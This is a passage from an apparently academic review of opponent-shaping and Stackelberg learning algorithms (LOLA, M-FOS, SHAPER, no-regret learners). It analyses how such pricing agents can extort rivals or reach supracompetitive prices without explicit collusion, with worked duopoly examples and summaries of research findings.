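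When η is 0.5, which again moves the rival to its best reply, each seller produces 0.4. The price falls to 0.20 and each seller's profit to 0.08. They would have earned 0.125 each by limiting their combined output to 0.5, so Δ is about −2.2. Each seller expands output to make the other cut back, as the riders in the Tandem game tried to do to each other, but neither cuts back.

If only seller 1 uses LOLA, its naive rival does cut back. Seller 1 produces 0.5 and earns 0.125, while the rival produces 0.25 and earns about 0.063. The table gives a seller's own profit in both markets for η = 0.5.

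| Market | Own rule | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices** | Naive | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| **Prices** | LOLA | 0.446 | 0.463 |
| **Quantities** | Naive | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| **Quantities** | LOLA | 0.125 | 0.080 |

A seller earns more by switching to LOLA in both markets, whatever its rival does. In the price market, switching adds only about half a percent to profit, which might not cover the cost of learning the rival's payoffs, and a seller gains far more when its rival switches than when it does. In the quantity market, switching adds at least 12 percent, but if both sellers switch, both earn less than if neither had. Sellers therefore have a much stronger incentive to use LOLA in the quantity market, where shaping benefits buyers.

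These figures use the 2017 rule, which leaves out the middle term of the LOLA gradient. With that term restored and η at 0.5, each seller behaves exactly like a Stackelberg leader. Price-setters then charge 0.714 each, and quantity-setters produce 0.5 each, which drives the price to zero. Levi and colleagues call a game "non-coincidental" if two Stackelberg strategies played against each other do not form a Nash equilibrium. They use this property to explain why shaping algorithms fail against copies of themselves in games such as chicken. Both duopolies fit the definition, but the two price-setting leaders earn more than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

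### Strategic complements and substitutes

In general, the shaping term has the sign of (∇₁∇₂V₂)(∇₂V₁). *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) introduced the terms economists use for the first factor. A move is more aggressive if it hurts the rival, as a price cut or an increase in output does when the products compete. Sellers' choices are strategic complements if aggression by one raises the other's marginal profit from aggression, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that marginal profit. These terms describe how the sellers' choices interact, not whether buyers see the products as substitutes.

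When choices are strategic complements, an agent that anticipates its rival's next step will compete less aggressively, because aggression would provoke more aggression. When choices are strategic substitutes, it will compete more aggressively, because the rival's best response is to back off. For competing products, anticipation therefore raises prices under strategic complements and lowers them under strategic substitutes.

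Whether anticipation raises or lowers prices depends on more than whether firms set prices or quantities. Bulow and colleagues note that both price and quantity competition can involve either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, and give quantity competition with constant-elasticity demand as an example of complements. Under such demand, a 1 percent rise in price always lowers sales by the same percentage, ε. A short calculation shows that a seller responds to its rival's expansion by expanding too if its market share exceeds ε/(1 + ε). At an elasticity of 0.8, that threshold is about 44 percent, so two equal sellers both exceed it, and LOLA would push them to restrict output.

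Price competition can also involve strategic substitutes. In Harrington's two-price table, for example, the low price gains a seller 2 when its rival's price is high but only 1 when its rival's price is low. This is why the shaping term pushes prices down in that table but up in the linear market.

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same division in a different way. Its pricing programs are naive and always end at the low price. But each firm chooses its program's learning rate in advance to maximise discounted profit over the whole path, so any anticipation is done by the firms. When a firm gains more from choosing the low price against a high-price rival than against a low-price one, faster learning by one firm slows the other's move to the low price, and both firms want the fastest program available. In the opposite case, faster learning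 speeds up the other's move, and a firm may do better with a slower program.

In one example from Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, two firms each earn 8 if both charge the high price and lose 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Both start by charging the high price 90 percent of the time. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm's best rate is about 0.91. The researchers prove that for a range of payoffs and starting points of this kind, there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose moderate rates and prices stay high for longer than they would with fast learning. Prices still end up competitive, so a regulator that checked only the final prices would miss the period of high prices.

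Higher prices do not always mean higher profits. Suppose the products are used together, like the computers and software in Dixon's example, and each seller's demand is 1 − p₁ − 0.5p₂. Both factors in the shaping term change sign, so the term is still 0.25ηp₁. But the Nash price of 0.40 is already above the joint optimum of 0.33, because neither seller accounts for how its price reduces the other's sales. LOLA with η at 0.5 raises the price to 0.42, which lowers both sellers' profits and leaves buyers worse off.

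### Conjectural variations

Long before machine learning, economists modelled firms that expect their rivals to react. A firm's conjectural variation is how much it believes its rival's choice would change if it raised its own by one unit. Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, attributes the idea to Bowley (1924) and explains what different beliefs imply for two identical firms choosing quantities. If each firm expects no reaction (0), the result is the Nash outcome. If each expects the other to cut output by exactly as much as it expands its own (−1), total output reaches the competitive level. If each expects the other to match its changes (+1), total output is that of a cartel.

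LOLA computes a belief of this kind. It predicts the rival's response as η times ∇₁∇₂V₂, which at a look-ahead rate of 0.5 is +0.25 in the price market and −0.5 in the quantity market. In *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff treat LOLA as a learner with a "gradient conjecture" about its rival. The resting points of the two worked duopolies satisfy their equilibrium condition, under which each player's payoff has zero slope in its own action once it counts the response it expects. On Rasmusen's scale, LOLA's belief in the quantity market is on the competitive side of zero for any positive η. To reach the cartel output, a seller would have to expect its rival to match its changes in output, but a rival that follows its profit gradient moves its output in the opposite direction.

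Critics objected that these beliefs may be wrong and that a firm holds them, in Rasmusen's words, "for reasons outside the model". Rasmusen also argues that they make little sense when both firms move at once. LOLA derives its belief from the rival's payoffs and an assumed learning step, but the belief is still inaccurate when the rival also uses LOLA. In the price market with η at 0.5, each seller expects a response of 0.25, while the other's resting price moves by 0.267. In the quantity market, the expected response is −0.5 and the actual response is −0.667.

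Bresnahan proposed in 1981 that firms' conjectures should be consistent, meaning that the response a firm expects from its rivals equals their real one. Giocoli's *The escape from conjectural variations* (2005) finds that most economists of 1924 to 1949 had refused to impose such a condition, partly because it required firms to forecast too well. Firms that deploy LOLA agents could reach consistency with little forecasting, by adjusting the look-ahead rate η until profits stop rising. Hutter treats η as chosen by whoever deploys the agent. In the price market, two firms that each choose the most profitable η given the other's choice end up at about 0.54, where their beliefs are exactly consistent, the price is 0.732 and Δ is 0.35.

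In the quantity market, the same adjustment pushes the look-ahead rates towards 1 and the market price towards zero. The best rate against a naive rival is 0.5, the best against 0.5 is 0.67, and the best against 0.67 is 0.75. Müller and Normann, in *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*, prove a related result for sellers of differentiated products with linear demand. If more profitable beliefs spread, the only stable beliefs are consistent ones, which correctly predict the rival's behaviour. Requiring consistency leaves a single price here because LOLA sellers can adjust only one number. Under Bresnahan's later and more general definition, every outcome is consistent, as Klemperer and Meyer (1988) showed in *Consistent conjectures equilibria*.

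Sellers can also act on such a conjecture without anticipating anyone. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) models sellers that each run small price experiments, estimate their own demand from the results and move towards the price that looks most profitable. If two sellers cannot see each other's prices but tend to experiment upwards at the same time, each one's sales fall less than if it had raised its price alone. Each seller therefore underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, and charges more. In the worked price market, experiments of equal size with a correlation of 0.25 lead to a price of 0.727, the same price that two LOLA sellers reach with η at 0.5. Shared repricing software or platform limits on how often sellers can update prices could produce such a correlation.

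Light and Wang prove that the sellers return to the Nash price if they observe all rival prices or if their experiments are independent. With other patterns of observation, prices can settle below Nash. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also finds that a wrong demand model can keep prices above Nash without punishment or coordination. So a price of 0.727 would not show that either seller had modelled the other's learning.

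### How far one step of anticipation goes

The formula for the linear price market allows larger price increases than those above. It gives the monopoly price at η = 2, but a firm using that rate assumes its rival will move its price four times as far as the rival's best reply would. Neither firm would want to adopt that rate alone, since the most profitable rate is close to one half.

Markets with only two prices can behave more abruptly. If LOLA programs replace the naive ones in the example from Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, the outcome depends on the look-ahead rate. At the starting point, a seller's naive gradient is −1.1, but its profit rises by 10.9 per unit of the rival's probability of charging the high price. At a look-ahead rate of 0.05, both sellers still move to the low price. At 0.15, the shaping term outweighs the naive gradient and both move to charging the high price every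 time, for a Δ of 1. But if one of the sellers is naive, both end at the low price. A Stackelberg leader would also have no reason to charge the high price, because its rival's best reply is the low price either way.

None of these sellers has a policy that punishes undercutting. In the linear price market, if both charge 0.727 and one cuts to 0.682, its best reply, its profit rises by about 0.4 percent. That gain lasts indefinitely if the other seller's parameters are frozen. If the other seller is still learning, its price drifts down to 0.715, and the first seller's profit ends about 0.4 percent below where it started. A patient seller might therefore be worse off for cutting, but a naive rival would also have lowered its price, because its own best price had fallen. Under Harrington's definition, the sellers are charging supracompetitive prices without colluding.

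## How mutual shaping turns into cooperation

Sellers that hold a single price between updates cannot punish an undercut, because punishment and reward require a policy that responds to history. Even with such a policy, a rival may need dozens of updates to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, but the LOLA rule looks only one update ahead. Later methods train an agent on the whole course of a rival's learning. Some of the resulting agents cooperate with each other, and others exploit any agent they face.

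### A game whose rounds are updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduced M-FOS, which treats the rival's learning as a game in its own right, the meta-game. One round of the meta-game is a whole episode of ordinary play, such as a long run of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Training works like this:

1. Both agents start with random policies.
2. They play an episode, and the shaper records what it earned.
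3. The rival updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. The shaper picks its policy for the next episode, and play resumes.
5. After 100 episodes, an outer learner adjusts how the shaper picks its policies, so as to raise its total over all 100. A fresh rival then takes the old one's place.

The outer learner needs only a record of which choices led to higher totals. It doesn't need the gradient of the rival's update or a copy of the rival's code, so any general-purpose method will work, and the researchers used PPO and a genetic algorithm. If a punishment lowers the learner's own reward at first but makes the rival more cooperative twenty updates later, the total includes that later benefit.

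The test game had the 2017 payoffs, with −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51, while the naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated often, then alternated between a lopsided policy and outright defection, and the naive learner never caught up. When two M-FOS agents trained together, they averaged −1.01 and mostly learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. It probably mattered that each agent at first met only naive learners, which the researchers gradually replaced with the other M-FOS agent.

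*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler design. The shaper keeps one fixed policy while a new rival takes 50 learning steps against it, and an outer loop then changes the policy to raise the shaper's total reward over those steps. One version differentiates through all the rival's steps. The other, which needs no access to the rival, runs the 50 steps 256 times with small random changes to the shaper's policy and moves the policy towards the changes that earned the most. In 12 two-player games, the shaper did as well as the best alternative strategy, and in the prisoner's dilemma it did clearly better.

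A firm could therefore deploy a shaping agent that no longer learns. Freezing the rival's parameters would not reveal such an agent, because it behaves the same way whether or not the rival is still learning. Its objective depends on who trained it. Balaguer and colleagues also trained a shaper to divide a common fund in a way that maximised the contributors' total welfare, and it still worked when the contributors were people.

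M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduces SHAPER, which needs only a single recurrent network for both. This network carries a memory from step to step, keeps it through the rival's updates, and resets it only when a new rival arrives. The agent can therefore react to what the rival just did, as tit-for-tat does, and also to how the rival has changed over many updates.

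Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER against naive learners in larger games, with 100 runs of each. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, about four times what naive learners earned with each other. In the Coin Game, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its partner −3.4. SHAPER had the same objective in both games, so the game determined whether shaping led to mutual gain or exploitation.

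All these methods need rivals whose learning can be reset thousands of times. A seller has one competitor and can't reset its learning, so it would have to train its shaper in a simulator with learning opponents and hope that the real competitor learns similarly.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, come closest to a shaper that a firm could use without inside information. They train an update rule in advance and then freeze it. The frozen rule uses only the agent's own payoff table and the record of play, so it needs no information about the rival's payoffs, parameters or learning method. It ranked first in a tournament that included methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. But when two copies trained together, each received credit for the average of both agents' payoffs. Some of the cooperation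 between copies may come from that shared objective, which independent competitors would not have.

### Extortion

M-FOS did so well against naive learners partly because the repeated prisoner's dilemma allows extortion, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only one round can impose a fixed ratio between the two players' long-run gains, whatever the other player does. Their worked example uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The payoffs in Harrington's pricing table are each 1 higher, so the example also applies to his two sellers.

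For example, A can force its gain over the competitive profit of 2 to be three times B's gain. It does this by charging the high price with the probabilities in the middle column.

| Previous round | Extortion, factor 3 | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charged high** | 11/13 | 1 |
| **A high, B low** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **A low, B high** | 7/26 | 1 |
| **Both charged low** | 0 | 0 |

If B always charges the low price, both sellers soon charge it and earn 2. If B always charges the high price, A matches it in seven rounds out of eleven and undercuts in the other four. A then averages 4.73 and B 2.91, which is the most B can get. A naive learner in B's position tends to drift towards always charging the high price. Press and Dyson found this in every simulation they ran, but did not prove that it must happen.

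The two sellers together average 3.82, which gives a collusion index Δ of 0.91. Extortion splits the collusive profit unequally, but the sellers still capture most of it. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of 1.

B might refuse A's terms if it thought that A would respond by easing them. Press and Dyson say that such a player has a theory of mind, and that the game then becomes one in which A proposes an unfair split and B can reject it, lowering both players' payoffs. A naive learner treats A as fixed, so it has no such reason to refuse. M-FOS learned extortion without being given the formula. Against a rival that always played the best reply to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS averaged a payoff of −0.71, and the two agents' payoffs lay close to the straight line that Press and Dyson describe.

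### From extortion to cooperation

If both sellers use the factor-3 rule and never change it, both earn 2, because each can have three times the other's gain only if both gains are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) makes the same point about any two extortioners. But if the sellers are still learning, A can raise its profit from 2 to 2.91 by always charging the high price while B keeps to its rule, and B has the same incentive. By trying to extort each other, the sellers therefore teach each other to cooperate.

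In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used this to explain how shaping leads to cooperation, and tested the explanation on agents that remembered one round and trained with exact gradients. "Learning-aware" agents, which see a rival play across many of its updates, learned to extort naive learners even when they began by always defecting. Two of these extortioners became cooperative when paired with each other. Agents that trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also came to cooperate reliably, over 32 runs. But learning-aware agents that trained only with each other remained in mutual defection.

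The unmixed group's failure matters most for the question of collusion. A learning-aware agent changes its parameters only after a long series of episodes, so two of them never see each other learn during that series. An agent that always defects therefore gets no sign that rewarding cooperation would change the other's behaviour. Naive learners visibly respond, so learning-aware agents are drawn to extort them, which gets the group out of mutual defection. Extortioners then push each other towards cooperation. This would also explain why M-FOS agents did well after starting out against naive learners. If so, two firms whose agents had trained only against each other could stay at the competitive price, while agents that had also met simpler learners would be more likely to collude.

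Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates its rival taking naive learning steps, starting from the rival's real parameters. After one or two steps, the simulated rival still resembles the real one, which is itself a shaper, so both pressures are present. After many steps, the simulated rival has become a naive learner, and only the incentive to extort it remains. In their experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but scored poorly when they looked many steps ahead, because each tried to extort the other. A policy learned with 20 look-ahead steps did extort a new naive learner. Looking further ahead can therefore make collusion less likely when both sellers do it in the same way.

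The researchers then replaced exact gradients with sampled play and gave the agents recurrent neural networks. The agents weren't told whether they faced a naive learner or another shaper and had to infer this from its play. In a mixed group, those trained with the paper's new method cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. With the M-FOS update instead, the whole group ended up defecting. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how that update weights present and future episodes. Mutual shaping can evidently fail for technical reasons even when the incentives favour it.

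### Cooperation with no shaping term in the code

The agents described so far had a learning rule or training set-up designed for shaping. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents, built at Google, used small recurrent networks that chose each move based on the whole game so far. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1.

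An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating on the opening move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had. The researchers tried two training methods. A2C is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the actions that turn out best. Over 10 runs, agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

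The A2C agents are naive learners by the definition used for LOLA's opponents, but in-context learning changes the outcome by letting an agent adapt to the game so far without changing its network's weights. An agent facing random opponents earns more if it works out whom it is playing and adjusts within the game. Once its opponents also adjust in this way, their reactions occur within the same 100 rounds, so the agent can learn to steer them through ordinary reinforcement learning.

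Two variations support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start whom it was facing, by giving it either the five probabilities that define a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. Both times the agents ended in mutual defection. The two changes may have worked in much the same way, because an agent that can recognise other learners can keep a separate policy for them, and that policy gets no practice against varied opponents. If the result carried over to markets, sellers' agents would be more likely to collude when they could not tell what kind of program they faced.

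The researchers also tested the links in the chain one at a time:

- **Adaptation.** A PPI agent that trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify each one during play and switch to the best reply.
- **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward.
- **Cooperation.** They paired two of the extortioners. Cooperation rose within each game as the agents adapted to each other, and then from game to game as their weights changed.

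The evidence is weaker for A2C, the method that developers are more likely to have on hand. An A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen opponent, compared with 0.9 for PPI, but its irregular play suggested that it had found a trick against that particular opponent. When two A2C extortioners met, they first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs later collapsed into defection. The A2C results also come from the best settings found in a search. Even so, the full mixed pool did produce cooperation with A2C, so a developer could end up with agents that shape each other without having written a shaping term.

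### From two players to a market

There are two reasons to expect collusion. First, tit-for-tat between sellers punishes undercutting, so two sufficiently patient sellers that learn this strategy meet Harrington's strict definition of collusion, which the single-price LOLA sellers never did. Second, many markets contain the required mix of opponents, since some sellers use fixed rules and others use programs that learn.

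The experiments leave out much of what makes collusion hard. The agents have only two actions, so undercutting is unmistakable, whereas a real seller can undercut by just one percent. The experiments also leave out customers whose demand shifts from week to week. In a real market, a seller whose sales fall may not know whether a rival's hidden discount or weak demand caused the drop, and if it punishes rivals after every bad week, it will start price wars by mistake.

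When sellers can choose any quantity, extortion could in principle raise prices further than in the two-price table. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) proposes an algorithm that sets its output so that its gain over the Nash profit is always k times its rival's gain. The rival then receives a fixed share, 1/(1 + k), of the joint gain, so it maximises its own profit by maximising the joint profit. With price 1 − q₁ − q₂, this leads to the monopoly price for any k, and k affects only how the sellers divide the profit. Because the algorithm responds to the rival's previous quantity, the ratio holds exactly only once the rival's quantity stops changing.

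Enforcing such a ratio no matter what the rival does is harder. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, prove that no strategy that switches between two quantities can enforce a factor above 1 in this kind of market. They also tested a strategy that enforces equal profits against a learning rival that could choose either the Nash quantity or its share of the cartel quantity. The rival learned to choose the cartel quantity every time, which they describe as promoting collusion.

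A firm can teach a rival to hold back its output without raising the market price. Here, the enforcing firm itself produced twice its cartel share in about 97 percent of rounds and flooded the market in the rest, so buyers paid less than the Nash price. Each firm earned 0.054 on average, compared with 0.111 at the Nash outcome.

With two learning rivals, even the restraint disappeared. The rivals mostly chose the Nash quantity and earned about 0.040 each, although both would have earned 0.050 by restricting output. The enforcing firm controls only the average of its rivals' profits, so either rival can still gain at the other's expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies of algorithmic collusion concern two sellers, and that collusion is harder to sustain with more, both in theory and in laboratory experiments.

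Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested shaping in games with three to five players in *Leading the Pack*. One SHAPER agent among naive learners usually raised the group's total payoff, but its advantage over naive learning faded as the number of players grew. Adding more shapers helped in a game where one volunteer is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when most were, because the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In games where most players had to cooperate for anyone to benefit, two shapers coordinated in a group of three, but shapers failed to do so in larger groups.

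A price-fixing arrangement resembles those last games, since one seller that keeps its price low can take customers from all the others. Punishment is also harder to target in a group. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives a many-player formula for Advantage Alignment in which an agent's own past results set a single weight that applies to every rival. So an agent undercut by one rival leans towards actions that hurt all of them, including those that kept their prices high. Despite the seven-player harvesting result, the evidence for collusion through mutual shaping is much stronger for two sellers than for five.

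### When one agent exploits the other

When one seller exploits another, buyers are not necessarily protected. When M-FOS exploited a naive learner, the two agents' average payoff was −1.33, about two thirds of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If those payoffs were profits, Δ would be roughly 0.68, although one firm would take the entire gain and the other would earn slightly less than the Nash profit. The exploited side sometimes gains as well. In a game about keeping a shared river clean, Meulemans and colleagues' shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

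A firm has a stronger reason to install M-FOS than LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching from naive learning to M-FOS raises an agent's return by 1.47 per round if the rival is naive and by 1.13 if the rival already uses M-FOS, roughly twice the gains from LOLA. The switch slightly lowers a naive rival's return, from −1.98 to −2.14, so the rival's owner has reason to replace it. If the replacement is another M-FOS agent, both could end up cooperating, so one-sided exploitation may be a stage on the way to collusion.

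That path is uncertain, because each M-FOS agent in these comparisons had trained against the particular opponent it faced. The results also depended on the outer learner. Against LOLA, the version trained with a genetic algorithm averaged −0.73, while LOLA averaged −2.09. The version trained with PPO averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is close to full cooperation. A firm could not have predicted from the game or the objective which result it would get.

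In a version of chicken where a crash gives each driver −100, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, while two M-FOS agents almost always avoided the crash. When M-FOS played LOLA, the agent that could commit first had the advantage. M-FOS initially had to start from a random policy. LOLA drove straight after its first update, and M-FOS gave way, averaging −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When the researchers let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

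## Committing first: Stackelberg learning by sellers and by platforms

In chicken, the agent that could commit first had the advantage. Such an agent is called a Stackelberg leader, and Stackelberg learning trains an agent to act as one. A leader expects the other player, the follower, to adapt completely to its choice, whereas a LOLA agent anticipates only one small learning step. A seller can lead by committing to a price or a whole pricing algorithm, and a marketplace can lead by committing to rules about which sellers it displays.

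### The leader's gradient

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff derive the leader's gradient in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. Write r(θ₁) for the follower's best reply to the leader's parameters θ₁. The leader climbs V₁(θ₁, r(θ₁)), so its total derivative includes the effect that passes through the follower's reply:

dV₁/dθ₁ = ∇₁V₁ − (∇₁∇₂V₂)(∇₂²V₂)⁻¹ ∇₂V₁

The new factor, ∇₂²V₂, is the curvature of the follower's payoff in its own parameters. It is negative at a smooth peak, so the second term has the same sign as LOLA's shaping term. The two rules differ only in that LOLA uses the look-ahead rate η where the leader's gradient uses −(∇₂²V₂)⁻¹. A given shift in the follower's gradient moves its best price much further when its profit has a broad peak than when the peak is sharp, but LOLA with a fixed η uses the same predicted response in both cases.

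The formula works only if profit has a smooth peak. In Harrington's two-price table, a seller's single-round profit is linear in its own probability of charging the high price, so the curvature is zero and the inverse doesn't exist. The leader has to know the follower's curvature in addition to everything a LOLA agent has to know.

Real followers take time to find their best reply. Fiez and colleagues therefore make the leader learn more slowly than the follower. In their duopoly experiment, the leader's step size shrinks as 1/k and the follower's as 1/k^(2/3), where k counts the updates. After 1,000 updates the follower's steps are ten times as large, so it is close to its best reply each time the leader moves. The follower is an ordinary naive learner. The researchers prove that the pair converges under certain conditions, but outside zero-sum games it may settle at a point that is not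 a Stackelberg equilibrium.

In that experiment, two firms choose quantities, the market price is 100 minus total output, and unit costs are 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. By the paper's formulas, naive learning leads to a price of 35.7. When the leader commits first, it raises its output from 30.7 to 46, the follower cuts its output from 33.7 to 26, and the price falls to 28. The leader's profit rises from about 940 to 1,058, and the follower's falls from 1,133 to 676. Profits in the noisy simulation came within 3 percent of these values. Buyers gain from the lower price here, whereas a leader that sets prices in the linear duopoly charges more than the Nash price.

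If the follower always has a single best reply, the leader earns at least as much as at its best Nash equilibrium. The follower may earn more, as in the price duopoly, or less, as in the quantity duopoly.

### Pricing against a learner that never threatens

A price is a weak commitment because a seller can change it within seconds. But deploying an algorithm commits the seller to a pattern of responses until someone replaces it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which one seller commits to a reasonable learning algorithm and a second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

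The researchers call the first seller the learner and the second the optimizer. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm. Whatever its rival does, over a long game its average profit will be at least what the best single fixed price would have earned in hindsight, minus an arbitrarily small amount. The optimizer may use any method, but the researchers focus mainly on one that draws its price from the same distribution in every round. Such a seller ignores its rival's actions, so it cannot make threats.

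Their main model is a simple form of Bertrand competition. A buyer always buys one unit from the cheaper seller, and the sellers share the sale if their prices are equal. Costs are zero, and prices run from 1/k to 1 in steps of 1/k. The monopoly price is 1, because the buyer buys at any price. The competitive price is at most 2/k, which is close to zero when the steps are small.

If the optimizer always charged 1, the learner would learn to charge slightly less and make every sale. Suppose the optimizer instead draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1, ignoring the steps for simplicity. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The learner therefore settles at 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The optimizer makes the sale when its draw falls below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average,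 although neither seller has punished or rewarded the other.

The optimizer can do better with another distribution. Suppose it lets the learner earn v. To keep the learner from earning more than v at any price x, the optimizer must price above x with probability at most v/x. If this probability equals v/x, every price from v to 1 is equally good for the learner, and a tiny adjustment makes the learner prefer a price just under 1. The optimizer's profit is then −v ln v, which reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, when v is also 1/e.

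| Optimizer's pricing | Learner settles at | Learner's profit | Optimizer's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 1** | just under 1 | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| **Even draw from 0 to 1** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| **Best fixed distribution** | just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

With the best distribution, the optimizer charges the full price of 1 in about 37 percent of rounds and lets the learner make the sale. In the other rounds, the optimizer makes the sale at an average price of 0.58. The learner keeps its price high because it earns so much in the rounds when it does sell. To sell in every round, it would have to charge 0.37 or less, which would earn it no more overall.

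### What the theorems guarantee

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this outcome doesn't depend on a clever optimizer. If the optimizer earns at least as much as evenly random pricing would earn it, then both sellers' profits, and the average price, stay above fixed fractions of the monopoly level however small the price steps are. This holds against every no-regret learner. The proof has three steps:

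1. Against an unchanging price distribution, a no-regret learner must play a best reply in almost every round, since otherwise it would accumulate regret.
2. Against evenly random prices, the learner could earn at least 0.2 by charging 0.5. It therefore never settles below 0.2, which leaves the optimizer some profitable sales.
3. An optimizer that averages a profit of c must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned c²/8 by always charging c/2, so without regret it earns at least about that much.

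The last step shows that the learner also profits. Its revenue is far above the competitive level, so its owner would have little reason to withdraw it.

The proven constants are tiny. The optimizer's guaranteed profit is 6/625, just under 0.01, though the calculation above gives 0.125 for the same random pricing. Using 6/625 in the third step guarantees the learner only about 0.00001. The competitive price can be as high as 2/k, so the optimizer's guaranteed profit exceeds it only when there are more than about 200 price steps.

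The evidence for near-monopoly prices is numerical. The researchers computed the best fixed distribution for grids of up to 200 steps and found that each seller earned about 1/e, for a total of 2/e, or roughly 74 percent of monopoly revenue. They leave an exact formula for the price grid as an open problem, but the continuous calculation above explains where 1/e comes from.

They also extend the theorems to a smoother market in which the higher-priced seller keeps some customers. The guarantees still hold, but the competitive price is low only if buyers respond strongly to price differences. Both models fix total demand, so a high price never drives buyers out of the market, and both let each seller observe the other's full price distribution. In real markets, sellers have less information and lose more sales by charging high prices.

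The researchers call the learner the leader because it deploys its algorithm first, but this label can mislead. Within the pricing game, the optimizer sticks to a distribution of prices and the learner adapts to it. The optimizer therefore collects the Stackelberg leader's payoff, as the researchers explain in a footnote. A firm that enters a market second can take the leader's position simply by facing a rival that learns. In the Bertrand model, this has little effect on how profit is divided, since each side gets about 1/e.

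A first mover that optimised over all algorithms would use threats. In one construction from the paper, the other seller charges 1 for about half the game while the first mover slightly undercuts it, and then the first mover lets the other seller make the sales for the rest. If the other seller disobeys in the first half, the first mover charges the lowest possible price until the end. Each seller earns about half the monopoly revenue, and the buyer pays close to 1 throughout. Threats would raise the average price from about 0.74 to nearly 1, so banning them would leave most of the overcharge in place.

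### An equilibrium between algorithms

The high price could still be temporary if one of the firms wanted to replace its algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues rule this out for a learner with a stronger property, no swap regret, meaning that it could not have gained by switching from one price to another every time it charged the first. A 2019 theorem by Deng, Schneider and Sivan shows that no strategy against such a learner earns noticeably more than the Stackelberg leader's payoff, which the optimizer can get by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution. The learner also has little to gain from switching, because no algorithm does noticeably better against a fixed distribution than one that learns the best reply.

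So neither firm can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that uses threats. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the firms choose algorithms instead of prices, and it doesn't require either firm to move first. For example, if the first firm replaced its learner with a copy of the optimizer's best distribution, each firm would earn about 0.30, which is less than the first firm earns with its learner.

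By contrast, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two mean-based no-regret learners end up at competitive prices in the Bertrand model. A mean-based learner almost never uses a price that would have earned clearly less, on average so far, than some other price. Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards the options that have performed best, is mean-based, as are several other common no-regret algorithms.

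The proof works down from the top price. Charging 1 is always worse than charging some lower price, so both learners eventually stop using it. The next price down is then the highest in use, so it is also worse than some lower price, and the argument repeats. The proof's bound on the number of rounds grows with k^(3k), a factor that has 79 digits for 20 price steps. Actual convergence may be far faster, but the theorem doesn't establish that prices would fall within any useful period.

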